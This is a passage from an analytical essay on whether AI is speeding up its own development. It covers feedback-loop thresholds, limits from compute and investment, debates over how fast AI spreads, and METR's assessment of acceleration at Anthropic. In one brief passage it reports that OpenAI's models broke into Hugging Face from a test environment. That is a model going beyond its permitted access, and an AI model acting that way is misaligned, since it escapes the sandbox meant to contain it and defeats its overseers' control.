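Five percent is enough if full automation brings software close to the threshold, because software then needs very little help from elsewhere. With shortfalls of 0.02 for software and 0.3 for chips, cross-effects of 0.3 and 0.03 would be enough, since their product, 0.009, is more than the product of the shortfalls, 0.006. If software were 0.3 short instead, the product of the same cross-effects would be ten times too small.

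### How much weight can the six-year result bear?

The simulation takes the automation as given, so "within six years" is not a prediction about the early 2030s. The timing also depends on how far above the threshold the loops are. Jones's law, the equation behind the earlier estimates of r, shows roughly how. The table assumes that efficiency initially triples every year and that nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

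| Total elasticity | Corresponding r | Time to a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.18 | About 6 years |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | About 18 years |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Never |

Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, so the available data can't distinguish between these rows. Links between sectors make it easier to get above 1, but nobody has measured them well. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that need estimating once the condition includes money and compute. One is how much a gain in AI capabilities raises economic output, for which they find little direct evidence. They calibrate only the software loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower, and leave the full condition to future work.

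Six years is also barely longer than the four to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Unless construction became much faster, the loop through new factories could run only about once in that time. Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from software, better chip designs, and factories that already exist or are under construction.

Trammell's objection that only so many researchers can do useful work at once applies here too, but he still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion. So his argument is a better reason to doubt the six years than the acceleration.

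### The least automated tasks

Many economists have a more basic objection. Charles Jones, who formulated Jones's law, and Christopher Tonetti argue that the tasks least automated by AI limit growth.

The arithmetic is similar to that of compute and labour in the previous section. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, that extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another (a ρ of −1), and that AI makes some of the tasks 1,000 times as productive. If AI does this for half of them, total output only doubles. At 95 percent of the tasks output rises about 20-fold, and at 99 percent about 91-fold. (If the people whose work AI takes over move into the remaining tasks, output can rise further, to about four times its old level in the first case.)

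In such an economy, making AI better at the tasks it already does adds almost nothing to output. Output grows mainly because the share of work that still needs people shrinks. If that share halves every ten years, growth is steady. For growth to accelerate, each halving has to take less time than the last.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that they do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI can take over the hardest tasks. Past automation was slow, which is some evidence that this will be slow too. But earlier machines were each built for a few tasks, whereas a sufficiently general AI could learn many at once.

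The objection also applies more to some loops than others. The money loop depends on what customers all over the economy will pay, so slow progress in hospitals or construction can hold it back. A loop of robots and chip factories only needs the tasks in its own supply chain to be automated. It can run without automated haircuts, but it would stall if nobody could automate the installation of one essential machine.

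### How the money loop runs now

The money loop can start without robots. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200 percent. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the growth in capacity, and better and cheaper chips account for the rest.

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that AI output grew by over 2,000 percent a year after adjusting for quality. That adjustment reflects better algorithms and the falling price of a given level of performance. The adjusted figure is a reasonable measure of what users get, but it doesn't measure the money companies have to buy chips. If a model becomes ten times as good and competition forces its maker to keep the price the same, the maker has no more money to spend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues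 cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth considerably more to their users than AI companies earn from them.

Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth at about threefold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the first months of 2026. But most of the money the laboratories spend still comes from investors who expect much higher revenue later.

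Outside funding makes the money loop both faster and more fragile. Suppose a company's revenue covers a third of its spending, and each year its revenue triples while its spending grows 2.4-fold. Revenue catches up after about five years, and investors have to cover the gap until then. If they lose confidence in the third year, the company has to cut its chip orders even though its revenue is still tripling. Companies that borrow to build also risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow as expected.

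Investors have reason to commit money in steps. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects investors to prefer roughly tenfold increases, deciding after each one whether to continue. Each decision has to wait for the results of the previous investment, so longer construction times also delay further funding.

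The loop can sustain itself only if the finished models earn enough to pay for the next round, and the size of the spending doesn't show that they do. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that American GDP was 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than if business spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend. That gain comes from building data centres, and it would be just as large if the AI inside them turned out to be useless.

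### Is compute growth already slowing?

Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch's newer figure is for the capacity that companies add each quarter. These additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months.

The two figures are compatible, since one measures the total stock and the other the additions to it. But if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards 2.5-fold as well. Epoch sees some signs that additions have slowed further since 2024, but warns that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips begin to count.

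Epoch AI's data-centre research found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every 7 months, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites improved by roughly 40 percent a year. Even with that improvement, a record site needs about 2.3 times as much power each year, and five years at that rate would multiply its needs by 64.

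Chips may be a tighter limit than power. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that the number of ASML's most advanced machines will restrain growth from about 2028. The author expects a second slowdown after about 2032, when companies retire old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. (If an industry adds the same number of chips every year and each lasts five years, its stock stops growing after the fifth year.)

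A reader objects that TSMC will not repeat its mistake of building too little factory space, and that Google and Chinese companies would fill any gap Nvidia left. The author replies that transistors no longer shrink much and that each new generation of chips needs more time on the same scarce machines. This reply answers the point about factory space well, but it is weaker if ASML can make more of those machines. Chips also need fast memory packaged with them, so a memory shortage would hold back finished systems even if TSMC could make enough processors.

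Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* also includes a forecast of slower scaling. One speaker estimated the recent pace at about fivefold a year, expected it to fall within about two years, and thought it probably already had.

### Running out of GDP

Even with enough power and chips, AI companies can't spend more than the economy can provide. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote both *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and the paper with the six-year simulation, calls this problem "running out of GDP". Productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research.

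This limit could arrive soon. If a country spent 2 percent of its GDP on AI compute and that spending grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 10 percent in less than two years and exceed the country's entire GDP in about four and a half. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Compute could still grow faster than spending, because chips keep improving. If each dollar buys 35 percent more computing every year, as Epoch estimates, and the economy grows by 3 percent a year, compute would grow by about 40 percent a year instead of tripling.

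AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster, which is the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model. The money loop may therefore have two phases. In the first, now under way, AI companies take a growing share of the world's investment. This can continue for a few years whether or not AI raises productivity much. The second phase requires AI to raise output across the economy, which depends on how quickly other firms adopt it. If the second phase hasn't started when the first ends, compute growth slows sharply.

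Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown would do to AI capabilities. They assume that the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

They use OpenAI's models for past growth because OpenAI has the most data on both quantities. For future growth, they use the company's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, reported in 2025. After that, they assume growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate.

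Under this formula, if compute growth fell from threefold to 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would grow about 30 percent as fast. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and it would then double about every 14 months.

A slowdown in compute growth delays the most demanding milestones the longest. If models can already do day-long tasks half the time, they may be able to do week-long tasks half the time before compute growth slows. Doing week-long tasks 80 percent of the time takes more doublings of task length, and more of those doublings would happen during the slowdown.

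The forecast assumes that the ratio between compute growth and horizon growth stays constant. That is plausible if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of past algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs. But the forecast leaves out the possibility that AI researchers improve algorithms using existing hardware. If the software loop became self-sustaining, the time horizon could keep growing quickly even after spending on chips levelled off.

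## How fast does AI spread through the economy, and what pushes back?

The money loop eventually depends on AI making customers more productive. People can use a new model as soon as a company releases it, but with earlier technologies, businesses took decades to reorganise enough for output to rise much. The software loop depends far less on customers' productivity, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has found a use for it.

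### From invention to reorganised work

The best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published in April 2025. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and obstacles.

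| Stage | Usual measure | How long it can take | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Months for a new model | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product | Uplift studies | Almost no time for a chatbot, over 20 years for self-driving cars | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | Surveys | Months to attract users, probably years to change habits | People have to learn, and worry about safety |
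| Reorganisation | Economic statistics | Decades, judging by electricity | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

AI can reach many people while having little effect on productivity. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out that this use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than 1 percent.

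*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to such models automatically. At least some of the delay occurred because users had to select the models from a menu and few did, which a company can fix in one update.

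### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology. A better model doesn't change malpractice law or modernise an air traffic control system that still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is elsewhere.

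People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. The dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, dates from the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, according to DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Factories gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, because the large gains required new layouts, skills and business models.

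Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year in the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The economy then grew twice as fast for ten years from 1915. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that the gains from steam also came slowly, arriving only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

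A few precedents show that weak productivity figures in the early years can precede very large effects, so disappointing statistics today would be poor evidence against a later acceleration. There are too few precedents to predict how long AI's effects will take.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, recounts that AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed about three hours of training to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to learn from real roads and could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable skills are more like driving than chess. If so, those skills will improve only as fast as people let AI practise them, however quickly the underlying algorithms improve.

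### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with nearly all of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk, the project's members say they expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth.

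The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, rather than the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, while its doctors are already using ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The questions were different, so both figures could be right, but neither measures how much of a doctor's work AI does.

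AI may also be able to help integrate itself into companies. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced companies to restructure jobs around them. For example, an AI agent might study a company's software, write any missing connections between programs, and test them.

This is probably the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, though it removes only part of the delay. An agent can't authorise its own access to patient records, and employees have never written down much of what they know about how their company works. Competition would speed adoption where a fast newcomer can take customers from careful firms, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws, but it would help much less in air traffic control.

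The AI Futures Project also denies that learning from experience has to take long. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades of trials. This is a fair objection to any fixed limit on the pace, but we don't know when AI will learn that efficiently. Until it does, the need for real-world practice remains a constraint.

### Much more code, slightly more software

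Recent adoption figures are high, but they may not distinguish a company that drafts a few emails with AI from one that has rebuilt its business around it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Shimabukuro (2026), found that 88 percent of organisations used AI and that generative AI had reached 53 percent of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch. That is faster than the personal computer or the internet spread, though Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because a computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing.

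Software offers a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work is public. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimates that AI writes about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6 percent.

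Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects among developers who adopted the newer tools. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub users and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

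| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage, which makes the two strong complements. In the earlier formula for compute and labour, this is a ρ of −3. If the two inputs counted equally, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise the output of the next stage by only about 26 percent.

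That ceiling applies only while people do the next stage. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent and all the tools together raised them by 30 percent, so output has grown with newer tools, but far less than the amount of code has. If AI could review code reliably, the gap between code written and software released might shrink quickly.

Even the extra releases may not have added much that people use. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, and changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never had even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

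They also can't observe most software that companies write for internal use, including the research code of AI laboratories. A laboratory's training program doesn't need app store users to be useful, so the flat usage figures are weak evidence about the software loop. The shortage of human review is more relevant, since Anthropic has reported the same problem.

### What reinforces adoption and what dampens it

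AI adoption partly drives further adoption. Customers reveal where a product fails, which helps its developer improve it. A company that has trained its staff and reorganised its records for one model can switch to a better one more cheaply. And if a rival delegates more work to AI, a company may feel it has to do the same, perhaps with less checking than it would like.

This pressure doesn't always raise output. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where productivity gains can feed an arms race between opposing sides, with little benefit to society. They also expect the market to limit delegation to AI somewhat, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

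Accidents slow adoption most where someone is held responsible for them. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor see such failures as a major reason hospitals and courts still prefer simple statistical models. By contrast, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, its owner took it offline only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

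Laws and politics can slow adoption even when the technology works. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among the obstacles to deployment, and doubts that competition will easily overcome them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if AI progress became self-sustaining. Local opposition to data centres restricts the supply of computing power rather than the demand for AI.

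### Did the pauses of 2026 slow research or only products?

A company can hold back a product without slowing its research. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally without putting it on general sale.

OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in stopped some of the company's frontier training, which is part of the software loop, as well as delaying a product launch.

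The amount of research the company lost is harder to estimate. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and researchers can often keep working on algorithms with existing models while a training run waits. The longer delay to the large run for future versions of Astra may have mattered more, but its effect depends on what those versions would have contributed. Astra itself still came out in September. A long pause that also kept researchers from using existing models would slow the feedback loop far more.

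Anthropic's planned 14-day wait directly targets the feedback loop in AI development. It would also apply to every new frontier model, whereas OpenAI's pause was a response to one incident.

### What doesn't have to wait for adoption

Slow adoption delays AI's effects on the wider economy, but research inside an AI laboratory can move ahead even if hospitals, banks and courts have not reorganised to use the technology. Anthropic says that until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents much as people at other technology companies did. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 and 2026 they had agents that could write and edit entire files.

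The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to keep adopting AI faster than others, because they face little regulation and already know how to use it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce, which includes AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. Even if that happens, research may not speed up in proportion. The agents could produce more code and experiments than anyone has time to check, much as GitHub's developers wrote 17 times as much code but made only 1.3 times as many releases.

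Cunningham and colleagues note that a laboratory able to automate its research might still employ people to do it, because of regulation or slow adoption within the company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. Their evidence for obstacles to deployment is much stronger than their evidence for obstacles to building. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

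Laboratories still depend partly on the economy. If customers adopt AI slowly, laboratories have less revenue to spend on chips, and AI improves more slowly at skills that need practice in the real world. But a laboratory that has already raised its money and bought its chips could run the software loop for years before either problem stopped it.

Slow adoption also does not prevent every kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. To cover that case, "deployment" has to include giving a model tools inside the laboratory.

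## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the acceleration can sustain itself. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the increase to AI. Much of the other evidence is weaker because it measures how much AI the laboratories use, and a laboratory can use a lot of AI without producing better models any sooner.

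### Code and computing power

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Among the GitHub developers described earlier, releases grew far less than the amount of code.

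Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of someone's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

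OpenAI has instead published a figure for computing power. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, it said the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference", or running models to write the company's own code, had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less.

This is somewhat better evidence than lines of code, because research compute is scarce. A chip running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so OpenAI must have thought the agents were worth the lost experiments. It may have been wrong, and the figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

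### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how independently its models work. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5.

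The index is based on internal documents such as Slack messages, and it measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time, staff could do at most about 1.35 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.74), unless AI also sped up the other 74 percent. It probably does, but the index doesn't measure by how much. The number of AI agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, roughly 30,000 in August, doesn't measure the speedup either.

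OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although that system would also work under human supervision.

Tests of research ability have had more mixed results. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem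 and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing a good direction is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because it comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

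There are similar gaps elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results in a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in judgement and execution.

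### How much more people get done

Estimates of uplift range from a loss to a twelvefold gain.

| People | AI tools | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced open-source developers | Early 2025 | Randomised trial by METR | Tasks took 19 percent longer |
| 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | Survey by METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| 130 Anthropic research staff | Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Company poll | About 4 times |
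| Anthropic staff | Best internal model, October 2026 | Informal polls and interviews | About 12 times |

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarises the first result, which comes from the only randomised trial in the table. Random assignment matters because developers might otherwise use AI mainly on the tasks where it helps. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, before most of the increase in AI-written code at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about today's tools.

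METR surveyed the 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Their estimates are much lower than those of Anthropic's staff, possibly because Anthropic's staff have better models and more experience with them. Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and warns that many people in its own poll may not have thought carefully about the question.

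The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the twelvefold figure from METR's assessment. Staff had reported about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The new figure is an average, so a few very high answers could have raised it a lot. If five people answered 3, 4, 5, 8 and 40, the average would be 12 but the median would be 5.

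Small staff surveys have influenced safety decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgement relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

### Are the models improving faster?

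Faster research should eventually show up as faster improvement in the models. Anthropic says the time horizon has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to show whether the trend is still getting steeper. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what the organization can measure without new tasks.

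AI capabilities can also improve faster for reasons other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. People could have developed those models without help from AI, so the acceleration is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

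METR's assessment of Anthropic is more informative because METR included unreleased models and looked for the cause of the acceleration. METR took no payment, and its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

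The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

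Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and they make a noticeable difference. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The newest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two other caveats from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

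The technology writer Ramez Naam had raised a similar doubt about Mythos Preview. He used Claude to convert the model's score to Epoch's public scale, and the jump looked smaller. But his score for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't seem to match Epoch's published number, so the conversion may contain errors. His objection is a reason for caution about Anthropic's scores, but I would not rely much on the size of his correction.

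### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. It guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that means 80 percent of the additional speed, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that to 1.9 times.

The effect on software must be larger than on overall progress. Suppose software and compute each accounted for half of earlier progress, and compute has not sped up. Software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, because the average of 2.8 and 1 is 1.9. That is a large change, but much smaller than the twelvefold gain staff reported.

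METR's 80 percent figure is harder to check than its benchmark estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI plausibly accounts for most of the present acceleration, but people outside the two organisations mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

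In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It was less cautious in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

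The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and it matters mainly because companies attach consequences to thresholds like 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR also found that the public August report understated the overall acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

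### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a doubled pace could be a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the three factors described earlier, whose product must be more than 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The first factor is the returns to research effort. The estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so this factor is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. The second is how much capabilities rise when algorithms become more efficient. Comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute gives a value of 6.5, so doubling efficiency raises the ECI by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

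The remaining factor is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. To reach the threshold, effort has to rise by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, per point. With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, so the 4.5 points gained from one doubling have to double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer.

Cunningham and colleagues then use Anthropic's own figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was ln 4 ÷ 16, or 0.087 (about 9 percent). Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so the feedback would be a little more than half as strong as it needs to be.

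The table shows how this result changes with other inputs.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Strength (threshold is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift, the top of METR's survey range | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift in labour that is one third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Twelvefold uplift over 24 ECI points | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |
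| Fourfold uplift, with efficiency growing 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

The correction in the third row is probably the most important, because research needs compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers' salaries. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift to labour multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

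The twelvefold figure in the table comes from the latest reports by Anthropic's staff. A twelvefold uplift over 16 points would almost exactly meet the threshold. But the staff were using a newer model than Opus 4.8, so the gain was probably spread over more than 16 points. The table's 24 is only an illustration.

The last row crosses the threshold because it uses the highest estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list. It may overstate the returns, because if AI already does some of the research behind that growth, research effort has also grown faster than threefold. For example, if running coding agents like OpenAI's made up 5 percent of research spending and grew 100-fold in six months, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, the required gain would then rise from 15 to about 21 percent per point.

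### Average gains and recent gains

The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, so it may understate the recent gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models become more useful. If the first 10 points raised the uplift to only 1.5 and the last 6 raised it to 4, the recent gain would be about 16 percent per point, slightly above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9 percent.

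The reports from Anthropic's staff allow a rough check of the recent gain. Their estimate doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. To meet the threshold, that doubling would have to come from no more than 4.5 ECI points. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, with efficiency tripling and training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, the ECI should rise by about 17 points a year. At twice that pace, three months would bring about 8.5 points. A doubling over 8.5 points is a gain of 8 percent per point, close to the original estimate. (The exact time between the two reports matters a lot here. If it was seven weeks, the result would be right at the threshold.)

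This check again treats personal productivity as research effort, so it probably overstates the loop's strength. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On this evidence, the loop is more likely than not still below the threshold, but the inputs are so uncertain that I would not be very surprised if it weren't.

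### What the laboratories claim

Some people building AI systems sound much more certain that AI is already speeding up its own development. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Clark told Axios in May that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

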